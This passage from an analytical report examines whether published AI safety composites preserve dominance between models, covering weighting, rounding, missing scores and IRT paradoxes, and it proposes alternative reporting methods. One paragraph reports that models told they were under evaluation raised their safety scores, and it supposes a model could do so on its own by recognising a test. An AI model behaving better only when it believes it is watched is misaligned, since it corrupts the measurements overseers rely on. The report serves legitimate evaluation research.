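A latent score is attractive mainly because it can compare models with different sets of results, but the proof of dominance preservation no longer applies to them. Suppose a benchmark of plain harmful requests has a difficulty of −2, a benchmark of jailbreaks has a difficulty of 2, and both have a slope of 1. A scores 85% and 35%, and B scores 80% and 30%, so A dominates B. If evaluators run only the first test on A and only the second on B, the estimates are

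- −2 + ln(0.85/0.15) = −0.27 for A
- 2 + ln(0.30/0.70) = 1.15 for B

B comes out well ahead. More prompts wouldn't fix this error, because it doesn't come from sampling. Both models do worse on plain requests and better on jailbreaks than any single ability would predict, so a model looks weak when tested on plain requests and strong when tested on jailbreaks. If one ability did explain all the scores, using different test sets would add only noise. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* presents a common scale for different item sets as an advantage over raw pass rates, which is true if the items measure a single ability.

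Epoch AI cannot rely on that assumption completely either. In an introduction to the method, it says that capturing a model's capability in a single number is an over-simplification. Still, the assumption lets the index rank two models that have no benchmark in common.

### When a slope is negative

Even when no results are missing, a higher score on a component with a negative slope lowers the estimated ability, as happened with the over-refusal test OR-Bench-Hard in the one-ability fit described earlier.

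The ECI's rule that slopes must be positive would prevent this reversal. But if most of the other benchmarks reward strictness, the best-fitting positive slope for OR-Bench-Hard would probably be close to zero. The estimate would then preserve dominance but give almost no weight to whether models answer harmless questions.

### When a right answer lowers an ability

When safety benchmarks measure at least two traits, it seems natural to estimate several abilities at once. The logistic formula can be extended to two abilities by replacing a(θ − b) with a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + d. Models of this form are called linearly compensatory because strength in one ability can make up for weakness in the other. In *Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, Hooker, Finkelman and Schwartzman (2009) showed that a right answer can lower one of a person's estimated abilities in such models. They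 proved that, with maximum-likelihood estimates, this is possible on any test except one in which each item measures only one ability.

An invented safety test shows how it happens. One benchmark contains disguised harmful requests. To pass, a model must recognise the disguise and be willing to refuse. A second benchmark only asks the model to say which requests are disguised. Let W be willingness to refuse and R be recognition, and suppose that

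- ln(s₁/(1 − s₁)) = W + R for the first score, s₁
- ln(s₂/(1 − s₂)) = R for the second score, s₂

A model that scores 50% on both benchmarks has W = 0 and R = 0. If its second score rises to 73% and its first stays at 50%, R rises to 1, and W must fall to −1 to keep W + R at 0. The new version dominates the old one, yet its estimated willingness to refuse is lower. An index that gives W two-thirds of the weight and R one-third falls from 0 to −0.33.

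It is sensible to infer that a model that recognises disguised requests more often but complies with just as many of them is probably less willing to refuse than it seemed. *A Note on Explaining Away and Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response* (van Rijn and Rijmen, 2012) identifies the paradox as a case of "explaining away", in which evidence for one cause of an outcome changes the probability of another. This estimate may be useful to a researcher who wants to know why a model fails, but ranking models by it gives developers a reason to make them worse at recognising harmful requests.

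The effect is common enough to matter in real tests. *Prevalence and Magnitude of Paradoxical Results in Multidimensional Item Response Theory* (Finkelman, Hooker and Wang, 2010) examines an English test for ten- and eleven-year-olds that measured reading and writing as one ability and listening as another. When the two abilities were assumed to be uncorrelated, most pupils could have raised an ability estimate by getting some answers wrong. Assuming a positive correlation removed most of these cases but not all. The same assumption would do little for refusal strictness and truthfulness, which are almost uncorrelated among chat models.

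A safer method is to estimate one ability per benchmark, as *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* does before looking for shared factors. If all item slopes are positive and every model answers the same items, each safe response raises the estimate for its benchmark. Combining the estimates with positive weights then gives an index that preserves dominance across items, though the choice of weights is again a value judgement.

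### Why safety is a harder case than capability

Scores on capability benchmarks correlate well enough that a single ability is a reasonable first approximation, although Epoch AI considers it too simple. The evidence for a single safety ability is much weaker. Spagliardi and colleagues fit a single ability to each benchmark separately, but doubt that safety is one trait, because a model may reliably refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection. When a safety benchmark saturates, its harder replacement may therefore test a different behaviour, and a shared scale would treat the two behaviours as the same.

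Some of the ECI's other rules also suit capability better than safety. If a model has several scores on one benchmark, for example with different amounts of thinking time, Epoch AI takes the highest to measure the upper end of what the model can do. A safety evaluator would usually want the lowest. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in one setting and 30% in another, taking the highest score gives a 98% pass rate, but an attacker will look for the setting where 30% succeed.

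The requirement for four scores between 0.1 and 0.9 keeps uncertain estimates out of a capability index, but on saturated safety tests it can exclude the safest models. If we convert every failure rate in Hu and colleagues' table to a pass rate, 12 of the 13 models qualify. The exception is Opus 4.6, which has the highest average but only two results within the range, on SafeToolBench (62.7%) and XSTest (32.2%).

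Difficulty is also less stable in safety than in mathematics, because attackers change their prompts when a defence starts to work. A mathematics problem stays equally hard however many people attempt it, at least until it leaks into training data. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that difficulties and slopes are specific to a particular set of models, rather than fixed properties of the items.

Finally, a capability test measures a model's best effort, whereas a safety test is meant to show how it ordinarily behaves. In an experiment in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, researchers told models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction raised their estimated ability on HarmBench by a median of 1.69 units, enough to lift a pass rate from 80% to about 96% on items with a slope of 1 and equal difficulty. A model that recognised a test without being told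 could raise its own score in the same way. The researchers detected most of the prompted cases by comparing the new estimate with an earlier one and by looking for improbable response patterns, but they did not try models trained to evade these checks.

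## Do published AI safety scores respect dominance?

Published safety composites nearly always score a dominating model above the model it dominates. The exceptions come from rounding rather than from the formulas. Most of the evidence is in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies and is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The report also reprints four composite scores for the companies' models: HELM Safety, AIR-Bench 2024, TrustLLM and the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index. The next table adds a smaller ranking from EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026). The counts and recalculated averages in this section are this report's own, based on the published figures.

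| Composite | Components | Compared | Comparable pairs | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety | 5 tests | 7 models | 6 of 21 | 0 |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 4 areas of risk | 8 models | 21 of 28 | 0 |
| TrustLLM | 6 qualities | 8 models | 4 of 28 | 0 |
| Risk Index | 6 tests | 7 models | 3 of 21 | 0 |
| AI Safety Index | 6 letter grades | 9 companies | 31 of 36 | 1 |
| EuroSafeAI | 3 scores | 17 models | 74 of 136 | 1 |

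The counts leave out one model from HELM Safety and one from the Risk Index because each seems to lack a score. These two gaps distort the rankings more than rounding does.

The share of comparable pairs varies widely between benchmarks. AIR-Bench's four parts all measure how often a model refuses risky requests, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. TrustLLM's six parts range from truthfulness to privacy. Mistral's model has the lowest total on TrustLLM, but only Claude Opus 4.7 dominates it, because no other model is more truthful than Mistral's.

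### HELM Safety

HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, uses five tests (Kaiyom, Ahmed et al., 2024). Three appeared in earlier sections. HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam test whether models resist harmful requests, and XSTest adds harmless requests that look harmful. The other two are SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 short, plainly harmful requests, and BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions that could reveal social stereotypes.

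On BBQ, the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct option. On the other four tests, two language models judge each response, and the score is the mean of their marks. The overall score is the unweighted mean of the five test scores, from 0 to 1, with higher meaning safer. The Future of Life Institute retrieved these results in May 2026 but found none for Meta's model, Muse Spark.

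| Model | HarmBench | SimpleSafetyTests | BBQ | AnthropicRedTeam | XSTest | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-max | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
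| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mistral Large | 0.47 | 0.91 | 0.14 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

None of the top three models dominates another, and BBQ is the only reason. On the other four tests, Qwen3.6-max dominates all seven other models. GPT-5.5 beats it by 0.02 on BBQ and Opus 4.7 beats it by 0.05, so the weight on BBQ determines which of the three comes first.

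Suppose BBQ has weight w and the other tests share the rest equally. The mean of the other four scores is 0.9875 for Qwen, 0.9775 for GPT-5.5 and 0.955 for Opus. GPT-5.5 overtakes Qwen when

0.02w > 0.01(1 − w),

which means when w exceeds 1/3. Opus overtakes GPT-5.5 when 0.03w > 0.0225(1 − w), or when w exceeds about 0.43. Even GLM 5.1, which has the worst XSTest score in the table, comes first if BBQ has more than 95% of the weight.

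An evaluator might reasonably give half the weight to social bias and half to the handling of harmful requests, which would put Opus first with 0.973, followed by GPT-5.5 with 0.969 and Qwen with 0.964. But scores with two decimal places aren't precise enough to rank models this close together. Allowing for rounding, the weight at which GPT-5.5 overtakes Qwen could be between 0.20 and about 0.65.

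HELM Safety also gives little weight to over-refusal. Only XSTest covers it, and 250 of that test's 450 prompts are harmless, so over-refusal makes up about 11% of the total score if every XSTest prompt counts equally. A model that answered BBQ as well as Qwen does but refused every other request would score 1 on three tests, 0.44 on XSTest and 0.94 on BBQ. Its average of 0.88 would put it ahead of five of the eight real models.

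### What the five scores conceal

Each of the five scores is an average, so one model can dominate another on all five without dominating it on the individual results being averaged. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used the individual responses of 81 models in HELM Safety to examine whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain which HarmBench prompts each model passed.

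The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted several statistical models to the rest and measured each model's error in predicting the hidden responses. A standard model with one ability had an error of 0.470. Allowing two or more abilities cut this to about 0.28. The error fell further, to 0.258, when the researchers gave separate abilities to direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text. A more flexible one-ability model had an error of 0.322, which was still higher than with two or more abilities.

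About a quarter of the HarmBench prompts ask for copyrighted text, so copyright has about 5% of the weight in HELM Safety. Suppose model X passes 60% of the copyright prompts and 95% of the others, while model Y passes all of the copyright prompts and 85% of the others. X then scores 0.86 on HarmBench and Y scores 0.89. If they tie on the other four tests, Y dominates X on HELM Safety even though Y is more willing to help with crimes.

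According to *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a HarmBench response that neither complies nor clearly refuses gets 0.5. A model too weak to understand any of the prompts could therefore score the same as one that refuses half of them and complies with the other half.

The choice of prompts can also affect whether one model dominates another. Kaiyom and colleagues gave nine models a second version of HarmBench, in which an automated attack had added text designed to defeat safeguards. Scores fell by about a quarter on average, but unevenly. GPT-4 Turbo dropped from 0.898 to 0.602, while GPT-4o mini dropped only from 0.849 to 0.765. Of the 36 pairs among the nine models, 7 changed order. If the attacked version were added as a sixth component, neither model in any of those 7 pairs could dominate the other.

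### How a missing score can raise an average

Gemini 3.1 Pro's published average is 0.87, but the mean of its five scores is 0.70. Without BBQ, the mean is 0.8725. Every other average in the table matches the mean of its five scores, allowing for rounding, so the most likely explanation is that Gemini's average leaves out BBQ.

The 0.00 is probably not a real measurement of bias either. Each BBQ question has three options, so a model that guessed at random would score about 0.33. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BBQ* explains that the test asks each question twice, once with too little context to answer it and once with enough. To score zero on all 999 items, a model would have to answer wrongly every time, even when it had enough context. In the Future of Life Institute's previous table, *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.96 on BBQ, and none of the six models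 scored below 0.93.

The testing software may have received no usable answers from the newer Gemini, perhaps because a filter blocked them or because they came in an unexpected format. Exact matching would mark such answers as wrong. A typing error is also possible, since a BBQ score of about 0.86 would produce the published average. Mistral's 0.14 is also below chance, but its average of 0.67 includes that score and would be 0.805 without it.

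HELM's documentation doesn't specify how its averages treat missing scores. Kaiyom and colleagues say only that they take the mean over all benchmark scores. The software's release notes, in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm*, show that the developers added averages to the results tables, later fixed a fault in them and improved the handling of content that Gemini blocks, but they don't cover empty cells. The published figures are therefore the best evidence, and they suggest that the software averages whatever scores it has.

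Other treatments would give very different results. *Missing data in benchmark scores*, a note on software for comparing methods, warns that filling a gap with zero, the midpoint or the column's mean changes the ranking, and that the right choice depends on the benchmark. The next table shows the results of applying these and some alternatives to Gemini's BBQ score.

| Treatment of Gemini's BBQ score | Gemini's average | Place among the eight models |
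|---|---|---|
| Leave it out for Gemini only | 0.87 | Joint 4th |
| Count it as 0 | 0.70 | 7th |
| Replace it with the midpoint, 0.5 | 0.80 | 7th |
| Replace it with the other models' mean, 0.74 | 0.85 | 5th |
| Replace it with Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.96 | 0.89 | 4th |
| Leave BBQ out for every model | 0.87 | 6th |

Leaving out a model's score on a test has the same effect as assuming that the model would have matched its own average on that test. As a result, a model can rank below one that it dominates. Gemini has no BBQ score. Suppose another model has the same scores as Gemini on the other four tests and 0.30 on BBQ. It dominates Gemini on the published scores, but its average is 0.76, so it ranks well below Gemini. Any BBQ score under 0.87 would give it a lower average than having no BBQ score.

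This reversal does not occur in the published table, because every model that dominates Gemini also has a higher average. But Gemini ranks above DeepSeek only because its average omits BBQ. On the four tests that both averages include, DeepSeek has a mean of 0.885 and Gemini 0.8725. DeepSeek's average also includes a poor BBQ score, which lowers it below Gemini's.

Gemini's AIR-Bench result has a different fault. Its overall score is 0.77, but its scores in the four risk areas are 0.81, 0.83, 0.82 and 0.85. A weighted average with non-negative weights can't be lower than every score in it, so either one of these figures is wrong or the overall score includes responses that the area scores omit. The second explanation is plausible because the release notes mention a fix to the way AIR-Bench handles empty responses. The discrepancy affects Gemini's rank, since 0.77 puts it just below DeepSeek,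 while an equal-weight average of the four areas would put it ahead by 0.83 to 0.79.

### The Future of Life Institute's letter grades

The institute's own index grades companies instead of models. Its Summer 2026 edition covers 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gives seven experts a file of evidence on each company, and they award a letter grade in each domain, weighting the indicators as they like. Each letter corresponds to a number, from 4.3 for an A+ down to 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D− and 0 for an F. A company's domain score is the mean of its reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the mean of the six domain scores.

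The report publishes each domain score only as a letter. The last column of the next table shows the overall score each company would get if the institute averaged those letters.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published score | Mean of letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | B− | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 | 2.55 |
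| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B− | 2.28 | 2.10 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C− | B− | 2.01 | 1.95 |
| Meta | D+ | D− | C− | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 | 1.05 |
| Z.ai | F | C− | D− | F | F | D | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C− | D− | F | D− | D | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| xAI | D− | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F | F | F | D− | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D− | 0.33 | 0.12 |

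Alibaba Cloud matches Z.ai in five domains and beats it in governance, so it dominates Z.ai on the published letter grades. Yet Z.ai has the higher overall score, 0.88 to 0.87.

Rounding causes this. The institute appears to round down, since Anthropic's 2.66 is an overall C+ even though it is closer to the 2.7 of a B−. An F therefore covers any score from 0 up to 0.7, and a C− covers any score from 1.7 up to 2.0. If Alibaba led by 0.30 in governance and Z.ai led by a total of 0.36 across the domains where their letters match, Z.ai's average would be 0.01 higher. Z.ai must have scored higher than Alibaba before rounding in at least one of those domains, because otherwise Alibaba's average could not be lower.

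At the top of the table, the letter grades also make Anthropic appear to dominate OpenAI, because Anthropic's grade is at least as high in every domain. Both companies have a C+ in risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute states that OpenAI leads there.

Rounding can't reverse the order of two scores, but it can turn a lead into a tie. If that was a company's only lead, its rival then appears to dominate it. Rounding can also hide dominance when a company leads in every domain by small margins. For example, a company that scores 2.6 in each of two domains dominates one that scores 2.4 in both, but all four scores become C+.

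At least two of the 31 comparable pairs of companies are therefore false. Another 18 are certain because one company has a strictly better letter in all six domains. These pairs match Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind with one of the other six companies, so each of those three scores higher than each of the six under any positive weights, regardless of rounding. The letters don't show whether dominance holds in the remaining 11 pairs, such as Meta and xAI, which both have an F in existential safety.

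The unrounded averages preserve dominance across the reviewers' grades if the same reviewers graded both companies. Not every reviewer graded every domain, but dominance is still preserved if those who graded a domain graded every company in it. For example, if a strict reviewer gives company P a 2.0 and company Q a 1.7, and a lenient one gives them 3.3 and 3.0, P averages 2.65 and Q averages 2.35. If the strict reviewer skipped Q, Q's average would rise to 3.0, above P's. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether any reviewer skipped a company.

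The grades may also not respect dominance among the indicators. A reviewer decides how much each indicator matters and could give a company a lower grade than another even if it did at least as well on every indicator. The smallest gaps in the overall scores mean little. If one of seven reviewers had given Alibaba a D− instead of an F in a single domain, its overall score would have risen by 0.7/42, or about 0.017, enough to erase the published gap with Z.ai.

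### The Risk Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI, publishes the Risk Index on its dashboard of model results. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* introduced it as the plain average of six tests, on a scale from 0 to 100 where lower is safer:

- Agent Red Teaming measures how often attackers can make an AI agent misbehave.
- The refusal set of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures how useful a model is for answering hazardous questions about viruses.
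- The miscalibration score from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy.
- MASK measures how easily pressure makes a model lie.
- Machiavelli measures deception in text-based games.
- TextQuests Harm measures deliberately harmful actions in text-based adventure games.

The Future of Life Institute lists the results as of 15 May 2026.

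| Model | Agent Red Teaming | VCT | Miscalibration | MASK | Machiavelli | TextQuests Harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 44.5 | 42.3 | 28.1 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 | 34.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41.5 | 84.0 | 41.9 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 90.1 | 43.9 | 42.5 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 | 47.1 |
| GLM 5.1 | 75.8 | 98.4 | 58.5 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3.6-max | – | 99.5 | 66.3 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 | 56.3 |
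| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.0 | 99.5 | 50.3 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 | 57.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 90.9 | 100.0 | 57.1 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 | 60.2 |
| Mistral Large | 90.9 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 | 69.3 |

The virology column has two conflicting descriptions. The institute describes it as the rate at which models *refuse* hazardous questions, which would make 100 the best possible result. The Center for AI Safety describes it as a measure of how useful models are for answering such questions, and only that reading makes sense in an index where lower is safer. Under the institute's description, the index would be rating DeepSeek and Mistral as less safe for refusing every hazardous question.

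Opus 4.7 has the best average by 7.5 points but dominates none of the other models. For instance, it does slightly worse than Mistral on TextQuests Harm, although it is at least 10 points better on every other test. Among the seven models with complete results, one model dominates the other in only three of the 21 pairs: GPT-5.5 dominates DeepSeek, and both Gemini and Grok dominate Mistral. The dominating model has the higher average in all three pairs.

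Even so, Opus would keep first place unless the weights changed a great deal. By Foster and colleagues' measure of robustness, a critic would have to move about 42% of the weight to TextQuests Harm before Grok could overtake Opus. On HELM Safety, redistributing about 17% of the weight is enough to move Qwen out of first place. The Risk Index therefore gives better evidence for its leader than HELM Safety does, even though fewer of its pairs are comparable.

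Newer models don't always do better on the index. When it launched, Claude Opus 4.5 led with 33.6, slightly better than its successor's 34.8.

Qwen3.6-max has no score for Agent Red Teaming, so its average of 56.3 covers only the other five tests. The omission helps Qwen, because most models do badly on that test. Qwen is fifth of eight in the published order. If we average the same five tests for every model, Gemini (55.6) and DeepSeek (54.1) move ahead, and Qwen falls to seventh.

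To stay ahead of Gemini on all six tests, Qwen would need an Agent Red Teaming score below 64.5. Only Opus and GPT-5.5 scored that low. If Qwen matched the other models' mean of 71.7, its average would be 58.9 and it would rank sixth. Its published rank may still be right, but it rests on the assumption that Qwen would do much better on the missing test than most of the other models did.

### EuroSafeAI's preliminary ranking

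EuroSafeAI ranks 17 models on a scale from 0 to 100 and labels its data preliminary. It lists Gemini 2.5 Flash sixth and DeepSeek V3.2 seventh, both with an overall score of 73. Gemini's three displayed scores are 55, 95 and 68, and DeepSeek's are 55, 96 and 68. DeepSeek therefore dominates Gemini on these scores but appears below it.

The averages of those scores are 72.7 for Gemini and 73.0 for DeepSeek, which both round to 73. Gemini might be ahead before rounding, if its two tied scores are slightly higher than DeepSeek's. But the list doesn't seem to rank tied models by their exact averages. GPT-5.3 Chat averages 71.0 on its displayed scores but comes below two models that average 70.7, although all three have an overall score of 71.

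EuroSafeAI says it gives equal weight to four dimensions, including historical accuracy and respect for human rights, but the table has only three component scores for each model. For all 17 models, the overall score equals the rounded average of those three, so the fourth dimension seems to have no effect on the ranking.

EuroSafeAI also converts the overall scores to letters, with a B covering 65 to 79. Fifteen of the 17 models get a B, including GPT-5.5, with component scores of 59, 100 and 68, and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, with 50, 78 and 67. GPT-5.5 dominates the DeepSeek model and leads it by 22 points on one component, but a reader who sees only the letters would think the two models equally good.

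### Averages inside other averages

Some of these composites are inputs to others. When the institute's reviewers grade companies on current harms, four of the nine indicators are the averages from HELM Safety, AIR-Bench, TrustLLM and the Risk Index. The reviewers also see the component scores, so an attentive reviewer could notice that Gemini's HELM Safety average doesn't match its component scores. But because the reviewers choose their own weights and their grades are confidential, nobody outside the panel can tell how much a faulty average affected the result.

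The effect could be large enough to change a company's overall letter grade. If every reviewer had lowered Google DeepMind's grade for current harms by 0.3, about one step on the letter scale, its overall score would have fallen from 2.01 to 1.96, and its overall grade from a C to a C−.

Meta's D− for current harms rests on different evidence from its rivals' grades. The institute had no results for Muse Spark on any of the four benchmark collections, so the reviewers used only the other five indicators, such as watermarking, privacy and safety incidents. The overall index still averages this grade with Meta's other five grades in the usual way.

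## What can be reported instead of, or beside, a single number?

Publishers could correct most of the faults in existing scores and still print one number per model. Whether they should is a separate question.

A headline number is quicker to read than the table of 13 models on nine benchmarks, which has 117 entries that few readers will work through. If the tests and the scale stay the same, a single number also shows whether a developer's new model is safer than its last one. It can put pressure on companies as well. The Future of Life Institute publishes its grades with notes on companies' progress and recommendations. A company with a low grade can't easily deflect attention to the one test it did well on, whereas nine of the 13 models could truthfully be advertised as non-dominated.

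Javaloy and colleagues add that anyone who has to pick one model must rank the options somehow, whether or not they state the rule. The person choosing therefore needs a ranking, but a publisher doesn't have to settle the trade-offs for everyone. In *Statistical Multicriteria Benchmarking via the GSD-Front*, Jansen, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2024) call a choice based on a weighted sum dubious unless the weights are perfectly justified. A single number also may not show what the tests leave out. Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found an explicit statement of the risks covered in only 72.

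### A diagram of the dominance order

The most cautious alternative is to publish only the orderings that follow from dominance. A Hasse diagram shows these orderings. Each model is a point, with a line down to every model it dominates, unless a third model lies between the two. A reader can find all the comparable pairs by following the lines downwards.

For the Future of Life Institute's letter grades, ten lines are enough to show all 31 comparable pairs:

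| Company | Lines down to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (non-dominated) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| Google DeepMind | Meta, Alibaba Cloud |
| Meta | xAI, DeepSeek |
| Alibaba Cloud | Z.ai |
| Z.ai | DeepSeek |
| xAI | Mistral |
| DeepSeek | Mistral |

Meta and Alibaba Cloud are on separate branches because neither dominates the other. Any errors in the scores carry over to the diagram. Rounding creates false orderings here, so evaluators should draw the diagram from unrounded scores.

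The diagram needs no weights and never hides a disagreement between components, but it may provide very little information. For the 13 models on nine benchmarks, it would have only five lines, and six models would not be connected to any other. Larger tables have the same problem. Of the 2,148 language models that Javaloy and colleagues searched, 487 were non-dominated on six performance tests and carbon emissions, which is too many to choose among by inspecting them one at a time.

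### Ranges of places

An evaluator who can't justify a single weighting may still be able to rule out absurd ones. They can then define a set of plausible weightings and find the best and worst rank each model gets across that set.

The next table does this for the seven models with complete results on the Center for AI Safety's Risk Index, which averages six tests with equal weight. In the third column, each test keeps at least three quarters of its original weight, and the remaining quarter of the total can be split among the tests in any way, so a test's weight can be between 12.5% and 37.5%. The last column allows any positive weights.

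| Model | Place with equal weights | Range with a quarter of the weight free | Range with any positive weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 1 | 1 | 1–5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 2–3 | 1–6 |
| Grok 4.3 | 3 | 2–4 | 1–6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 4 | 3–4 | 2–6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 5–6 | 2–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6 | 5–6 | 2–7 |
| Mistral Large | 7 | 7 | 3–7 |

The third column is much more informative than a diagram with three comparable pairs. There, Opus is always first, Mistral is always last, and the top four always rank above the bottom three. The last column shows how much these rankings depend on ruling out extreme weights. For example, DeepSeek can come second, but only if Machiavelli, the test of deception in text-based games, has more than 90% of the weight.

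A model that dominates another is ahead under every set of weights, so both ends of its range are better. But the two ranges can still overlap. Gemini dominates Mistral, yet its range of 2–6 overlaps with Mistral's 3–7, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Mistral beats Gemini under some weights. A table of ranges therefore needs a list of the dominance relations beside it. Evaluators also have to defend their choice of plausible weights, although this is easier than defending a single set.

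### Minimum standards before averaging

A minimum standard prevents good results on some components from offsetting a serious weakness on another. The evaluator sets a floor for each component, places every model that meets all the floors above every model that doesn't, and uses an average to rank the models within each group.

Ranking models that meet every floor above those that don't, and by average within each group, preserves dominance if the average does. When B meets every floor, any model that dominates B does too, so it can't fall into the lower group. The method limits compensation without creating the ties that the minimum score does because it isn't continuous, meaning a tiny change in one score can move a model past many others.

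Suppose an evaluator of the 13 models requires failure rates of at most 50% on the eight failure measures and a score of at least 50% on XSTest, taking that benchmark's percentages at face value. Six models pass. Opus 4.6, which has the highest average, fails because it scores 32.2% on XSTest, so GPT-5.4 comes first. Two of the six barely pass. Qwen3.5-35B leaks sensitive information in 49.7% of cases on PrivacyLens, and GLM-4.7 has a failure rate of 48.5% on Skill-Inject. Lowering the failure limit to 48% would exclude both. Sampling error matters most near a limit, because a model whose true rate is exactly at the limit will pass about half the time.

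The evaluator also needs a reason for each floor. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, bases its Minimal Standard for Safeguards on defences that other developers already use. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), meeting this standard doesn't certify a model as secure, but failing it means known defences would have stopped the attacks. Such a floor is easier to justify than a round number, though it will be too low if the whole industry is careless.

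An evaluator who normalises scores relative to the other models should do so before excluding any models. In an example from Javaloy and colleagues, a regulator sets a limit of 0.02 on a measure of a classifier's unfairness. They choose only among classifiers within the limit but calculate relative ranks using all the classifiers, so the limit doesn't change the scale.

### Fronts based on stochastic dominance

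Averaging a model's results discards information about how they vary from task to task. Jansen and colleagues use that information through *generalised stochastic dominance* (GSD). Their example includes two classifiers (programs that sort data into categories) and gives each one's accuracy and training speed on each data set.

| Classifier | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
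| X | 0.75, slow | 0.85, fast | 0.91, fast | 0.96, slow |
| Y | 0.99, slow | 0.91, fast | 0.85, fast | 0.75, slow |

Y is better on the first two data sets and X on the last two, so neither dominates the other on every data set. If we compare Y's result on data set 1 with X's on data set 4, Y's on 2 with X's on 3, and so on, Y is ahead in the first comparison, 0.99 to 0.96, and ties in the other three. Y therefore offers better prospects than X if the four data sets are equally likely.

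The general definition uses *utility functions*, which turn a set of results into one number. A utility function is compatible with the metrics if it meets two conditions:

- It gives a higher value to results that are at least as good on every metric and better on one.
- It values a change from y to x at least as highly as a change from y′ to x′ if the first change gains at least as much on every metric with meaningful differences, and its range on every ordinal metric contains the range of the second.

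Y GSD-dominates X if Y's expected utility is at least as high as X's under every compatible utility function. The GSD-front is the set of options that no other option strictly GSD-dominates.

The second condition lets an evaluator combine percentages with grades without deciding how far apart the grades are. In the earlier example, two models' replies had harm grades of 3, 3, 3 and 2, 2, 4, and the order of their means depended on the numbers assigned to the grades. GSD leaves the two models incomparable, which is the right result if nobody can justify a particular numbering.

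Jansen and colleagues prove that the GSD-front is never larger than the set of options that no other option beats on every data set. In a test of seven classifiers on 80 data sets, measured by accuracy, training time and prediction time, all seven were in that larger set, but only three were on the GSD-front. Evaluators who already average their components, however, should expect the GSD-front to be at least as large as the front they get from those averages, because GSD dominance generally implies dominance on the averages but not the reverse. The benefit for them is that the result doesn't depend on how they number the grades.

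The statistical test starts by assuming that a model is not on the front, meaning that some rival dominates it. For each rival, the test finds the compatible utility function least favourable to the claim that the rival dominates, and calculates the rival's lead under that function. It then compares this lead with those produced by randomly shuffling the two models' results many times. The model's place on the front is statistically significant only if the test rejects dominance by every rival.

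The burden of proof is therefore on the model, which suits a safety evaluator. But a failure to reject doesn't prove that a rival is better. Jansen and colleagues tested a new classifier against five established ones on 62 data sets and could not rule out that one of the five dominated it. They also calculated how many data sets could come from an arbitrary different source without changing a result. In the test with 80 data sets, one classifier's significant place among five would have held if up to seven of the data sets had come from such a source.

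Smaller samples give less protection. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) compared human writing with text that a language model produced by five methods. The comparison used 50 prompts, one automatic measure and grades from two of the researchers, who didn't know which text was which. Human writing had the highest average on all three measures, and its place on the Pareto front was statistically significant. That result would hold only if at most one of the 50 prompts came from a different source.

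GSD has other drawbacks. It needs the result for every task, which many safety leaderboards don't publish, and the calculations slow down as the number of results grows. The front also doesn't rank its members. Most importantly for safety, GSD treats tasks as interchangeable. If data set 4 in the example tested requests about biological weapons, Y's drop to 0.75 there might matter more than its 0.99 on data set 1. An evaluator could avoid this by running a separate comparison for each kind of harm. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (2024) describes a related method that uses a looser standard, "almost" dominance, and measures how far each pair of models departs from full dominance.

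### COPA

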